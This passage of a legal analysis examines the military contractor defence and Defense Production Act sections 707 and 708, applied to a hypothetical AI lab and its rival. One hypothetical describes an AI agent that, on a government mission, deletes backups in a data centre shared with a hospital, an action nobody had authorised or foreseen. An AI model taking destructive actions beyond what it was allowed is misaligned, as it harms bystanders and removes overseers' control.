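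Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justices Marshall and Blackmun, argued that five judges had given contractors a defence that Congress had refused to enact. He listed six bills introduced between 1979 and 1987 that had not become law. Two would have limited contractors' liability, and four would have made the government indemnify them. Justice Stevens wrote separately that Congress was better equipped to balance efficient procurement against the rights of injured people.

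Brennan also objected to deriving the defence from the exception for discretionary functions, because that exception protects the government and Boyle's father had not sued the government. United Technologies had disclaimed reliance on the exception three times, and the government's lawyer had said that the defence should not depend on it. Brennan thought the pass-through argument ignored the purpose of tort law. In his example, if a better hatch cost $20,000 per helicopter, fitting all 50 would cost $1 million and could avoid $7.25 million in verdicts. A manufacturer that feared those verdicts would fit the better hatch, which would save pilots' lives and government money.

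The failed bills are weak evidence of what Congress wanted, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Brennan's criticism of the derivation is harder to answer and helps explain why the Court has been reluctant to extend the defence.

He also feared that a procurement officer's "rubber stamp" would count as approval. Lower courts have partly addressed that concern. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who drowned in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that officials do not exercise discretion when they accept a contractor's decisions without substantive review.

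### From design to maintenance

On May 1, 1999, the tail fin came off an Army medical helicopter over Alabama, and the crash severely injured both pilots. DynCorp maintained the helicopter under a contract with the Army. The Federal Aviation Administration had warned in 1997 that similar helicopters could develop cracks in that part, and it told civilian operators to check for them with a magnifying glass at least every eight flight hours. The manufacturer issued its own warning in 1998. The Army considered both warnings but kept its existing procedure, which used a flashlight and a mirror. After the crash, X-rays showed cracks in four of the fleet's seven other helicopters, and none of the cracks were visible to the naked eye.

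In *Hudgens v. Bell Helicopters/Textron* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that *Boyle* protected companies that serviced military equipment, rejecting the pilots' argument that it covered only suppliers. The court reasoned that deciding how to maintain a military fleet requires the same kind of judgment as deciding how to design one, so it replaced "specifications" in the three conditions with "maintenance procedures". The Army's procedures were precise, with more than 130 daily checks and a repair manual of over 1,000 pages. DynCorp was not liable for omitting inspections that the Army had deliberately rejected.

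### Battlefield preemption

The Federal Tort Claims Act has another exception, for claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. Contractors argued that it should protect them too, although the Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) was an early case involving an automated weapons system. In July 1988 the *USS Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and several private companies involved with the system. The Ninth Circuit held that the combatant activities exception blocked the claims against both the government and the companies, because nobody owes a duty of care to the targets of authorised military force.

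Other courts went further and applied the exception to service contractors. By 2025 five federal appeals courts had accepted some version of this "battlefield preemption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025). The Second Circuit applied it only if the military had specifically authorised or directed the harmful act. Three other courts asked only whether the contractor was integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command, so a contractor could pass their test even while disobeying the military.

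### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day in 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, saw a man walking towards a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. When Hencely tried to question him, the man detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. It fractured Hencely's skull and injured his brain, leaving him permanently disabled.

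The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The military required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had approved Nayeb although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. Military rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except his work site and to keep him in constant view.

The Army investigated and found Fluor primarily responsible. Nayeb had slept on the job and left his work area without permission, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. He checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit after his shift. Nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

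Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit threw out the case because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that federal law does not displace a state-law claim over conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized".

Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner. The military told Fluor to hire Afghans and provide logistics, but according to Hencely it never told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools. Fluor could have obeyed both the military and South Carolina law by watching him. Thomas reasoned that the combat exception protects the military's own decisions, so it could protect a contractor only where the harmful act was in substance the military's decision.

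The federal government supported Fluor, even though the Army had blamed the company. Both argued that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and so bars suits like Hencely's. Thomas answered with cases including *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which a naval captain had seized a Danish ship on the Navy Secretary's orders. The orders exceeded what Congress had authorised, and the Court made the captain pay damages despite his good intentions. Alder should be more concerned about that precedent than Fluor was, because it might well follow an order that turned out to be unlawful.

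Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have barred the suit. He expected Fluor to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury would have to judge a wartime strategy. The parties might demand secret documents, question commanders under oath, and have to argue about Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Alito also noted that Fluor could have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military shared the blame, because Hencely cannot sue the military.

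His concern about evidence is reasonable, but barring every such suit would also protect contractors that ignored the military's orders. The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep sensitive documents out of court, although it does so reluctantly. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

### What is left of *Boyle*

*Boyle*'s three-part test survives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* describes the Supreme Court's decision as leaving *Boyle* undisturbed, as the Chamber had asked in a brief. Battlefield preemption has shrunk considerably. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the change as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the contractor's particular conduct. The decision displaced the D.C. and Third Circuits' tests as well as the Fourth Circuit's, according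 to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026). *Koohi* might still be decided the same way today, because the crew made the decision to fire.

The defence's extension to services is now less certain. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* did not "squarely govern" Fluor's case, partly because Fluor was providing services rather than equipment. He also cited a 2008 Defense Department statement that the defence did not protect service contractors. But *Hudgens* fits the logic of *Hencely* quite well, since the Army had considered the extra inspections and decided against them. A service contractor that followed a detailed manual still has a good argument, and it could often raise *Yearsley* as well.

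Labs that design their own products face another uncertainty. *Boyle* requires officials to have *approved* a design, but in places Thomas described it as protecting a contractor that the government *directed* to do the thing at issue. Someone suing Alder could argue that approving a lab's own proposal is not direction. That argument should probably fail, because Thomas also repeated the three conditions without criticising them, and under his holding authorisation is an alternative to an order. Alder would still be safer if the contract required the approved feature.

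### Why the defence does not reach the Sherman Act

The government contractor defence is a form of preemption, so it can displace state law but not another federal law. Judges can make rules where Congress has left a gap, but they cannot override a statute it has passed.

The phrase "uniquely federal interests" came from *Texas Industries*, which held that antitrust conspirators have no right to contribution because Congress had not authorised judges to create one. If judges cannot divide an antitrust defendant's damages among its co-conspirators, they can hardly excuse the defendant from paying them because it was working for the government.

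*LaCourse v. Defense Support Services* (2020) complicates this point. A widow sued the company that maintained her husband's F-16, which had crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Although her claim arose under a federal statute, the Death on the High Seas Act, the Eleventh Circuit applied the defence. It described the defence as extending the government's sovereign immunity to contractors, which is hard to reconcile with what the Supreme Court wrote in *GEO Group* and *Hencely*. The result is easier to understand, because a suit over a badly maintained jet is much the same whether the jet crashes on land or at sea. The three conditions suit both kinds of crash, but not a boycott, which has no specifications and no hidden defect.

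The defence would therefore not protect Alder from a federal antitrust claim over refusing to supply Birch or agreeing to stop training. The defence can displace state law, but it would probably fail against a state antitrust claim too. During the Second World War, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied an army base, and Thomas relied on that decision in *Hencely*. The defence also would not help if Alder broke a contract with Birch in order to build something for the government, because Birch would be suing over the broken promise, not the product's design.

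The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not allow civil suits for negligently designed software, so someone whose computers are damaged by careless design has to sue under state law, where the government contractor defence may apply. But if Alder intentionally built a tool to damage Birch's servers, Birch could sue under the federal Act, and the defence should not block the claim.

### A system that disables the wrong servers

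Suppose the Defense Department buys a system from Alder that finds and disables servers running stolen AI models. Military staff operate it, and a statute authorises the operation. The system also disables servers that run no stolen models, and two of the owners, Birch and a hospital, sue Alder under state law for negligent design. The cases from *Boyle* to *Hencely* concerned aircraft, a warship and a military base, so we can only predict how judges would apply them to an AI system.

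**Officials approve a detailed design.** The system compares each server's traffic with a "fingerprint" of the stolen model and immediately disables any server that matches. Alder tells officials that about one innocent server in 1,000 will match by mistake. It offers a second check that would catch most of these errors but take 20 minutes. Officials reject the check because thieves could copy the model in that time. The system then scans 40,000 innocent servers and disables 40.

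Alder should win. Officials approved the exact feature that Birch and the hospital complain about, the system worked as specified, and Alder disclosed the danger. Aircraft manufacturers have succeeded on similar grounds. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* reported on a suit over the filters that keep sand out of the Osprey's engines, in which the manufacturers argued that the Navy had approved the design. Being a bystander does not help the hospital, because Scalia expected the defence to cover claims by civilians over the noise of fighter jets.

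Small changes to the facts would defeat the defence:

- If Alder's own tests showed an error rate of one in 50, it would have known to expect 800 mistakes instead of 40. By keeping that from officials, it would fail the third condition.
- If a programming error disabled servers that did not match the fingerprint, the system would not conform to the specifications.
- If the FBI bought the system instead of the military, the answer could depend on the court. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has limited the defence to military equipment, while the Third Circuit has applied it to an ambulance.

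**Officials approve only a goal.** The contract requires the system to disable 95% of servers running a stolen model within an hour, and Alder decides how. Alder leaves out the 20-minute check to save money. As in the air conditioner example, Alder could have complied with both the contract and state law, because it could have included the check and still met the deadline. Alder would probably lose the defence.

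A ten-minute deadline would help Alder because it would rule out the check. Alder would still have to show that an official understood what would be lost by meeting the deadline. Sending the department 900 pages of code for someone to sign that afternoon would not be enough, since *Trevino* requires a substantive review.

Now suppose Alder supplies an AI agent that chooses its own methods, so nobody specifies exactly what it will do. Officials approve the underlying model, the tools it can use and a general instruction to stop stolen models from running. During an operation, the agent deletes backups in a data centre that Birch shares with the hospital, apparently to prevent the thieves from restoring their copy. Nobody at Alder or the department had considered that it might do this.

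Alder could argue that the agent's freedom to choose was part of the approved design, because officials accepted some unpredictability to get flexibility, as they might accept a heavier aircraft to get better armour. Birch would answer that officials cannot have made a judgment about deleting backups if the possibility never occurred to them. Birch generally has the better argument, because *Boyle* requires that an official considered the feature in question, and approving a broad capability is more like specifying only the air conditioner's cooling capacity.

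The result could depend on which feature Birch calls defective. Suppose Alder had offered a setting that made the agent wait for human approval before deleting anything, and officials rejected it as too slow. Birch could not easily sue Alder for leaving out that setting, but it could still claim that Alder had trained the model carelessly, since no official decided how careful the training should be.

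Adding a rule to the contract would not necessarily protect Alder. If the specifications prohibited the agent from ever altering systems outside an approved list, and the agent did so anyway, the product would fail the second condition. Like Fluor, Alder would have delivered something that departed from its instructions. A rule requiring the agent to show a military officer its plan before acting would be more useful. If the officer saw the proposed deletion, understood what it would destroy and approved it, the deletion would look much more like the military's own decision.

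The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier *knew* about, which gives a lab some reason not to look for them. Alder would have had to tell the department if it had seen the agent delete backups in testing, but if it had run few tests, it might have had nothing to disclose. State law can partly correct this, because Birch and the hospital could sue over the inadequate testing itself, and the defence would not stop them unless officials had approved the testing plan.

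## Section 707 of the Defense Production Act: protection for obeying an order

The judge-made defences would give Alder little protection for act 3, where it breaks its contracts with Birch to serve the government first. Congress addressed this problem in the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The Act lets officials move government orders to the front of a company's queue, and section 707 protects the company from liability to the customers whose orders it delays. Unlike the *Yearsley* defence, this protection continues even if a court later finds the government's order invalid.

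### The text, phrase by phrase

Section 707 has two sentences. The second forbids companies to charge more for orders that the government has prioritised, or to discriminate against them in other ways. The first contains the protection. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* it runs as follows:

- *"No person shall be held liable".* The Act's definition of "person" includes companies, so Alder qualifies, and so would its suppliers. The words concern being held liable, not being sued, so section 707 is probably a defence to liability. After *GEO Group*, Alder should expect to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal a ruling against it.
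- *"for damages or penalties".* This covers compensation and fines but not injunctions, so Birch could still ask a judge to order Alder to resume service. Birch could also end the contract. It could probably recover fees it had paid in advance for service it never received, since a refund is not obviously "damages".
- *"for any act or failure to act".* These words cover both doing something harmful and failing to deliver. They do not mention contracts, which is why lawyers disagree about whether they reach torts.
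- *"resulting directly or indirectly from compliance".* If Alder gives the government the chips that Birch had rented, Birch's loss results directly from compliance. If Alder delivers late because its own supplier was busy with a government order, the loss is indirect. A decision that Alder made for its own reasons in the same week is neither.
- *"with a rule, regulation, or order issued pursuant to this chapter".* The "chapter" is the DPA. Anthropic's letter in June imposed export controls, which rest on other law, so section 707 would not have protected it from American customers who lost service.

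The sentence ends by preserving the protection even if a court or other authority "thereafter" declares the order invalid. Under *Yearsley*, contractors bear the risk that the agency lacked the power it claimed, and Section 707 removes most of that risk. If officials order Alder to put military work first and a judge strikes down the order two months later, Alder should owe Birch no damages for those two months. The word "thereafter" suggests that Alder would lose the protection if it kept Birch waiting after the ruling.

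It is less clear how defective an order can be and still count as "issued pursuant to" the Act. An order signed by the wrong deputy secretary is probably still an order under the DPA, though an invalid one. A letter that cites the DPA and tells Alder to burn down Birch's offices is not really an order under the DPA. Courts have said little about the cases in between.

Section 707 also does not protect against antitrust suits by Birch or Alder's customers over acts 1 and 2, because section 708 denies antitrust immunity outside one special procedure.

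### Ninety late airliners

During the Vietnam War, Eastern Air Lines ordered nearly 100 jets from the manufacturer that became McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived late, by a combined 7,426 days, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million. Douglas blamed the delays on the war, since it and its suppliers had put military work first, often because officials asked them to without issuing a formal order under the DPA.

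In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit court of appeals threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Class and Greenspoon (2020), in *Defending the Producers*, draw two holdings from the case. The first is that section 707 is a defence to breach of contract, because it restates the common-law rule excusing a party whose performance has become impossible. The second is that the defence does not require formal orders, since an "informal but nonetheless concerted government priorities policy" was enough.

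That second holding is a broad reading of the statute, which refers to a "rule, regulation, or order". The practical argument for it is that officials who can compel a company seldom need to. If only formal orders counted, sensible suppliers would refuse to cooperate until they received one, which would delay the military's aircraft and add paperwork.

Alder should not read the case as protection for doing whatever an official asks. The informal policy in that case gave military orders priority. If an official asks Alder to cut off Birch and the government has no use for the freed capacity, no order is being given priority. The ruling also binds trial judges only in some southern states, and Birch could sue in California.

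Alder could also copy a term from Douglas's contracts with Eastern, which listed government priorities among the excuses for delay. The appeals court held that Douglas did not have to prove that a listed event was unforeseeable. A lab that signs a computing contract in 2026 would struggle to argue that government intervention was unforeseeable, so it should list the same excuse in the contract.

### Agent Orange

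The US military also used the DPA to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed over Vietnam. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Before approving the settlement, Judge Jack Weinstein had to estimate the veterans' chances at trial, which meant considering whether section 707 would have protected the companies.

The Act was more than three decades old by then, but Weinstein found only two cases that had analysed the section, both about contracts. He thought the section probably did not cover the veterans' tort claims. He reasoned that the protection should match the risk the government imposes when it puts its orders ahead of other customers' orders. He also doubted that Congress would have changed tort law so much without saying so, since it had been explicit in an earlier wartime statute that let the President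 indemnify contractors.

One of the manufacturers, Hercules, had made the herbicide at a plant in Jacksonville, Arkansas, and the site became badly contaminated. When the government sought cleanup costs, Hercules argued that section 707 protected it, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020) uses the dispute to show that section 707 does not provide blanket immunity, because a company has to connect the particular act to the order. An order to deliver herbicide does not ordinarily specify how a factory must handle its waste.

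Hercules also tried to recover its share of the veterans' settlement, about $18.8 million, from the government. It argued that by compelling production under the DPA, the government had implicitly agreed to cover claims by third parties. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–2, writing that Section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". Congress had passed detailed statutes that let agencies promise to indemnify contractors, and as Class and Greenspoon recount, the Court thought those statutes would be pointless if every compelled contract contained an implied promise to indemnify.

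The Court did not decide whether section 707 covers torts. But under its ruling, if Alder settles with an injured customer for $30 million, it can't recover the money from the Defense Department by arguing that it was only following orders. To be reimbursed, it would have to negotiate an indemnity under one of those statutes before starting the work.

### Whether torts are covered

Class and Greenspoon, who defend companies in product liability cases, argue that section 707 should cover torts. The best evidence is the section's wording, because "any act or failure to act" describes a careless design at least as naturally as a late delivery. The Commerce Department's matching regulation is just as broad.

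The history also supports reading the protection to cover more than contract claims. A similar clause in the Second War Powers Act of 1942 protected companies only for a "default under any contract or order". Congress used broader wording in 1950, presumably on purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal trial court acknowledged that the protection had once referred expressly to contracts, but still doubted that Congress had meant to make "such a major change in tort law" without saying so explicitly.

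It also seems unfair to compel a carmaker to build ventilators, as the government did with General Motors in 2020, and then make it pay for mistakes in an unfamiliar business. But if section 707 blocks the claim, an injured patient may get nothing from anyone. Weinstein's doubt is strongest here, because Congress usually provides some substitute when it takes away a whole class of injury claims.

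Weinstein's reasoning allows a middle position. He gave two examples of the risk the government imposes on a company: having to break other contracts, and greater danger to workers or users from "speeded-up production". The second example describes injuries, so it would be odd to cite his opinion for the view that section 707 can never cover a tort.

Suppose an order gives Alder ten days to deliver a diagnostic model to military hospitals, and Alder's usual safety testing takes six weeks. An error that the missing tests would have caught then harms a patient. Alder has a decent argument that section 707 protects it, because the error results fairly directly from the deadline. If the error came instead from a bug that Alder had ignored for a year, the order did not cause it. Judges could decide many tort cases by asking what the order caused, without first deciding whether section 707 covers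 torts at all.

Until an appeals court rules, a lab can rely on Section 707 fairly safely against contract claims, but relying on it against tort claims is risky. The *Boyle* and *Yearsley* defences may cover some of the same torts, and judges understand their conditions better.

### The meatpacking order that ordered nothing

In April 2020, as coronavirus spread through American meat plants, President Trump signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act. The order designated meat and poultry as critical materials and authorised the Agriculture Secretary to issue orders later. The Congressional Research Service found that it did not order any plant to stay open, though many people took it that way. The next day the Agriculture Department announced that it would first work with the companies to confirm that they would follow federal health guidance.

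Families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods in Iowa and Texas. Tyson argued that it had been following federal directions, citing the executive order and other federal messages from that spring. The Iowa suits concerned conditions at the Waterloo plant before Trump signed the order, so Tyson could not have been following it for much of what happened there. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a Texas case, the Fifth Circuit found that Tyson had received at most "strong encouragement" to stay open.

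Those appeals decided only whether the suits belonged in federal court, so they did not settle the scope of section 707. They do show that a defendant will need to produce an order, and that an executive order merely authorizing a Secretary to issue one is unlikely to be enough.

*Glenn* is compatible with *Eastern Air Lines*, an earlier decision from the same appeals court that had accepted informal requests. The Vietnam-era officials were running an actual system of priorities, and Douglas could point to military work that displaced Eastern's jets, whereas Tyson kept selling meat to its ordinary customers. A lab would look more like Douglas if it redirected chips to a named military project after a phone call, and more like Tyson if it carried on with its own business because the White House approved of it.

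### What Title I can order

The orders that matter most to section 707 come from Title I of the Act, which contains three related powers.

The first is the *priority rating*, which an agency puts on a contract to require the supplier to perform it before unrated work when the two conflict. Most ratings are "DO", but a few urgent programmes get "DX", which takes precedence over DO. A company filling a rated order must generally rate its own orders for the parts or services it needs, so ratings pass down the supply chain.

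Federal agencies routinely issue rated contracts and orders. They issued more than 2.5 million between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

The second power, *compelled acceptance*, lets the President require a company that can do the work to take a contract it does not want. However, the Commerce Department's regulations let companies reject some rated orders, including orders for things they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

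The third is *allocation*, which lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, cap the amount of a material available for some use, or direct a company to do or stop doing something, such as to stop producing an item. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and used allocation again to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

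The President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The President must also find that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual faces up to a year in jail. The fine is trivial to a frontier lab, but its executives would probably take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

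### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA during its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to provide its model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the government's legal position depended on what it demanded. The government could easily justify demanding priority access to the ordinary version of Claude, since agencies already use priority ratings to buy software. But the dispute was over the terms, and Anthropic was not refusing to give the Pentagon priority.

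One possible demand was for the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The government could call this an existing product on new terms, and rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service, so Claude without them was a product it did not sell. Rozenshtein thought both arguments were respectable, but that the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government.

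The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like making a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it does not normally supply. Courts have recently been unwilling to find sweeping powers in ambiguous statutes. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, though the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a lab's choices about training count as expression.

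He also noticed that the Pentagon's positions were hard to reconcile, because calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that the military should avoid its technology, while a DPA order implied that the technology was essential to the military. The Pentagon ultimately used the supply-chain designation, so the dispute did not produce a ruling on the DPA.

Section 707 does not clearly protect a company that gives in to a threat before any order arrives. Suppose Anthropic had given in that Thursday and moved computing capacity from a commercial customer to the Pentagon. The customer would have argued that there was no order to comply with. *Eastern Air Lines* would have helped Anthropic somewhat, but a company would do better to insist on a written order and then comply under protest.

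### Could Title I make a lab act against a rival?

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to serve the military, and most of Title I concerns that kind of service. When a rating delays Birch's work, the harm to Birch is a side effect. An order meant to harm Birch would be much harder to justify under the Act.

Suppose the Defense Department needs more AI chips than the market can provide. The President makes the required findings, and an allocation order limits commercial labs to 1,000 new chips a month each. Alder, a chip seller, must then refuse to sell Birch, a commercial lab, any chips beyond Birch's monthly limit. If Alder had contracted to sell Birch more, section 707 should protect Alder against Birch's claim for breach of contract.

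If the Defense Department has all the chips it needs and officials only want Birch to have fewer, the second finding becomes very difficult to make, because it depends on a defence requirement for the material itself. The government might reply that an order aimed at one company does not control "general distribution", so it needs no findings. It would then be claiming that the word "allocate" gives it unlimited power to cut off individual companies' supplies. A court that doubts whether the Act covers forced retraining would probably doubt this claim too.

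A training halt falls somewhere in between. An allocation directive could require Alder and other labs to move their data centres from training to military work. But if the data centres then sat idle, officials would have to explain how idle machines met a defence requirement.

Title I is least suited to act 4, the disruption of Birch's computers. Officials might place a rated order with Alder for "cyber services" and name Birch's servers as the target. That would move the job up Alder's schedule, but it would not give the government any new right over the servers. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

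If Alder carried out the attack, it would rely on the literal words of section 707. It would argue that the attack was an "act" resulting from an order that cited the DPA, and that the order's invalidity does not matter. The wording gives this argument more force than it should have. Birch should win by arguing that Congress protected compliance with orders about production and supply, and that an order to break into a competitor's network is not one, whatever statute it cites. Alder would also have to explain why it accepted the work, since the regulations normally let a company refuse to provide a service it does not perform.

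### Title I expires but section 707 does not

Congress made most of the DPA temporary and has had to renew the Act more than fifty times. Sections 707 and 708 are among the few provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I's powers to issue ratings and allocate supplies are temporary.

The Act's powers to issue rated contracts lapsed between October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explained at the time that companies still had to carry out existing rated contracts and kept their protection under section 707. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, although they could arguably place new orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating.

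Since then Congress has moved the deadline three times, to January 30, September 30 and now December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) reprints the last extension, a one-sentence clause in a spending bill. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Title I therefore remained in force after September 30 but will lapse again after December 11 unless Congress acts.

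If the power does lapse, the date on an order will matter. Alder could keep giving priority to a rated contract that it signed on December 1, but a new rating dated December 15 would rest on an expired power. Alder could argue that section 707 still protects it because the section covers invalid orders. Birch would reply that nobody can issue an order "pursuant to" an expired power, and that Alder's lawyers could easily have checked the expiration date. Alder should ask officials for a different legal basis before it breaks any contracts.

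A longer renewal has been under discussion all year. In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed extending the Act to September 2031 without other changes. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend it to the same date but limit the President's use of Title I powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August 13 it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

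The narrower trigger would have made Hegseth's threat more awkward, because the President would have needed to connect it to a declared emergency. But it might not have stopped Hegseth, because presidents often declare national emergencies and courts rarely question those declarations.

### Breaking a contract to serve the government first

Section 707 helps Alder most in Act 3. Suppose Alder has 10,000 chips, rents 4,000 of them to Birch, and uses the other 6,000 to train its own models. The Defense Department places a rated order for the use of 7,000 chips from March 1 to May 31, and Birch loses $10,000 in profit for each chip it has to do without.

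Alder cuts Birch off completely, gives the government its 7,000 chips and keeps training on the remaining 3,000. Birch sues for $40 million. Alder replies that it was complying with a rated order, which is true, but it did not have to take all 4,000 chips from Birch. If Alder had given up its own 6,000 first, it would have needed only 1,000 of Birch's:

$$1{,}000 \times \$10{,}000 = \$10\text{ million}$$

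On that view, section 707 covers $10 million of Birch's loss, and the other $30 million resulted from Alder's wish to keep training. The Commerce Department's regulations support Birch, because they require a company to change its delivery schedules only if it cannot otherwise meet the dates in its rated orders. *Eastern Air Lines* also treated section 707 as a form of the impossibility defence, and Alder could have kept serving Birch with 3,000 chips.

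Alder can point to the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, which lets a seller of goods facing a shortage divide what is left fairly and count its own manufacturing needs. The code may not apply, because renting out computing power is a service, but a judge might borrow its rule. A proportional split of the remaining 3,000 chips would give Birch 1,200 and protect Alder for the other 2,800 of the 4,000 chips, or $28 million. Cutting Birch off completely is hard to defend under either approach.

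The protection also ends with the order. If Alder does not restore Birch's access on June 1, it needs another excuse for the delay. Time spent reconnecting the machines probably results "indirectly" from the government's work, but a delay because Alder decided to finish its next training run first does not.

It shouldn't matter much whether Alder wanted the rating, because Section 707 does not require good faith and a company that lobbied for an order still has to obey it. But an email in which an Alder executive celebrates the chance to get rid of Birch would make a judge look closely at why Birch lost every chip. If the government's contract had no rating, Alder would have dropped Birch for another customer by choice, and would owe Birch damages unless it could prove an informal priorities policy like the one in *Eastern Air Lines*.

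A rating can also hurt Birch through a supplier it shares with Alder. Suppose Alder needs 2,000 more chips for the government's work and rents them from a cloud provider that also serves Birch. Alder passes on the rating, and the provider moves Birch to the back of the queue. Section 707 should protect the provider from Birch's contract claim. Birch might then sue Alder for interfering with the contract, which is a tort, and it is unsettled whether section 707 protects against tort claims. Alder would be in a strong position if it had rented only what the government's order required. The regulations do not let a company use a rating to obtain more than it needs, so if Alder took 5,000 chips and trained its own model on the extra 3,000, it would not be complying with the order.

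While a valid rating is in force, Birch is unlikely to get an injunction that would force Alder to disobey it. Section 707's omission of injunctions matters more once a court has held the rating invalid. The judge could then order Alder to reconnect Birch at once, even though Birch could not recover the profits it had already lost. Birch might value reconnection more than the money if it were in the middle of a training run.

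## Section 708 of the Defense Production Act: government-sponsored agreements among competitors

An order under the Defense Production Act can excuse Alder from its contracts with Birch, but it does not give Alder immunity from federal antitrust law. Under section 708(a), the Act provides no antitrust immunity or defence except the defence in section 708(j). That defence is for competitors that cooperate under an agreement the government has initiated, approved and supervised. Alder might use this procedure for act 2, its agreement with other labs to stop training new models.

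### What section 708(a) takes away

Suppose Alder obeys an allocation order that limits its chip sales to Birch, and Birch sues under the Sherman Act. Section 707 protects "any act" resulting from compliance with an order, but section 708(a) is later and more specific about antitrust. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress adopted the present rule in 1975, when it removed an older antitrust exemption for some acts done under the DPA.

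Alder can still argue that it never broke antitrust law. If officials send the same order to five chip sellers and each obeys separately, Birch cannot show an agreement among them. The Supreme Court rejected the landlords' challenge to rent control in *Fisher v. Berkeley* on similar grounds. Section 708(a) does not block this argument, because Alder would be denying that it committed an offence rather than claiming a defence that the DPA created.

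Alder might also argue that the order left it no choice, as in *Name.Space*. That argument is less certain because the court there called the protection an immunity, and Birch would reply that section 708(a) rules out any immunity that depends on a DPA order. Alder could answer that the immunity comes from how courts interpret the Sherman Act, so the DPA does not "convey" it. Judges would probably look for a way to protect Alder, since its executives could go to jail for disobeying the order. They would be much less sympathetic if Alder did more than the order required.

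Section 708 defines "antitrust laws" to include federal statutes but not state ones. Alder could therefore still raise section 707 against a claim for damages under Texas antitrust law, but not against the same claim under the Sherman Act.

### The approval procedure

Competitors cannot create a *voluntary agreement* by themselves. The procedure has seven stages:

1. *Finding.* The President finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
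2. *Consultation.* The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, consults companies and other interested groups. The official must first get the Attorney General's approval, and must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to industry.
3. *Rules.* The official issues rules for making and running agreements, with the Attorney General's approval, and publishes them at least 30 days before they take effect.
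4. *Meetings.* The official or a delegate chairs the meetings that develop the agreement, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman take part. The government gives seven days' public notice and keeps a verbatim transcript. Interested people can attend unless the official closes the meeting for a recognised reason, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.
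5. *Approval.* The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor having no agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and must publish that finding.
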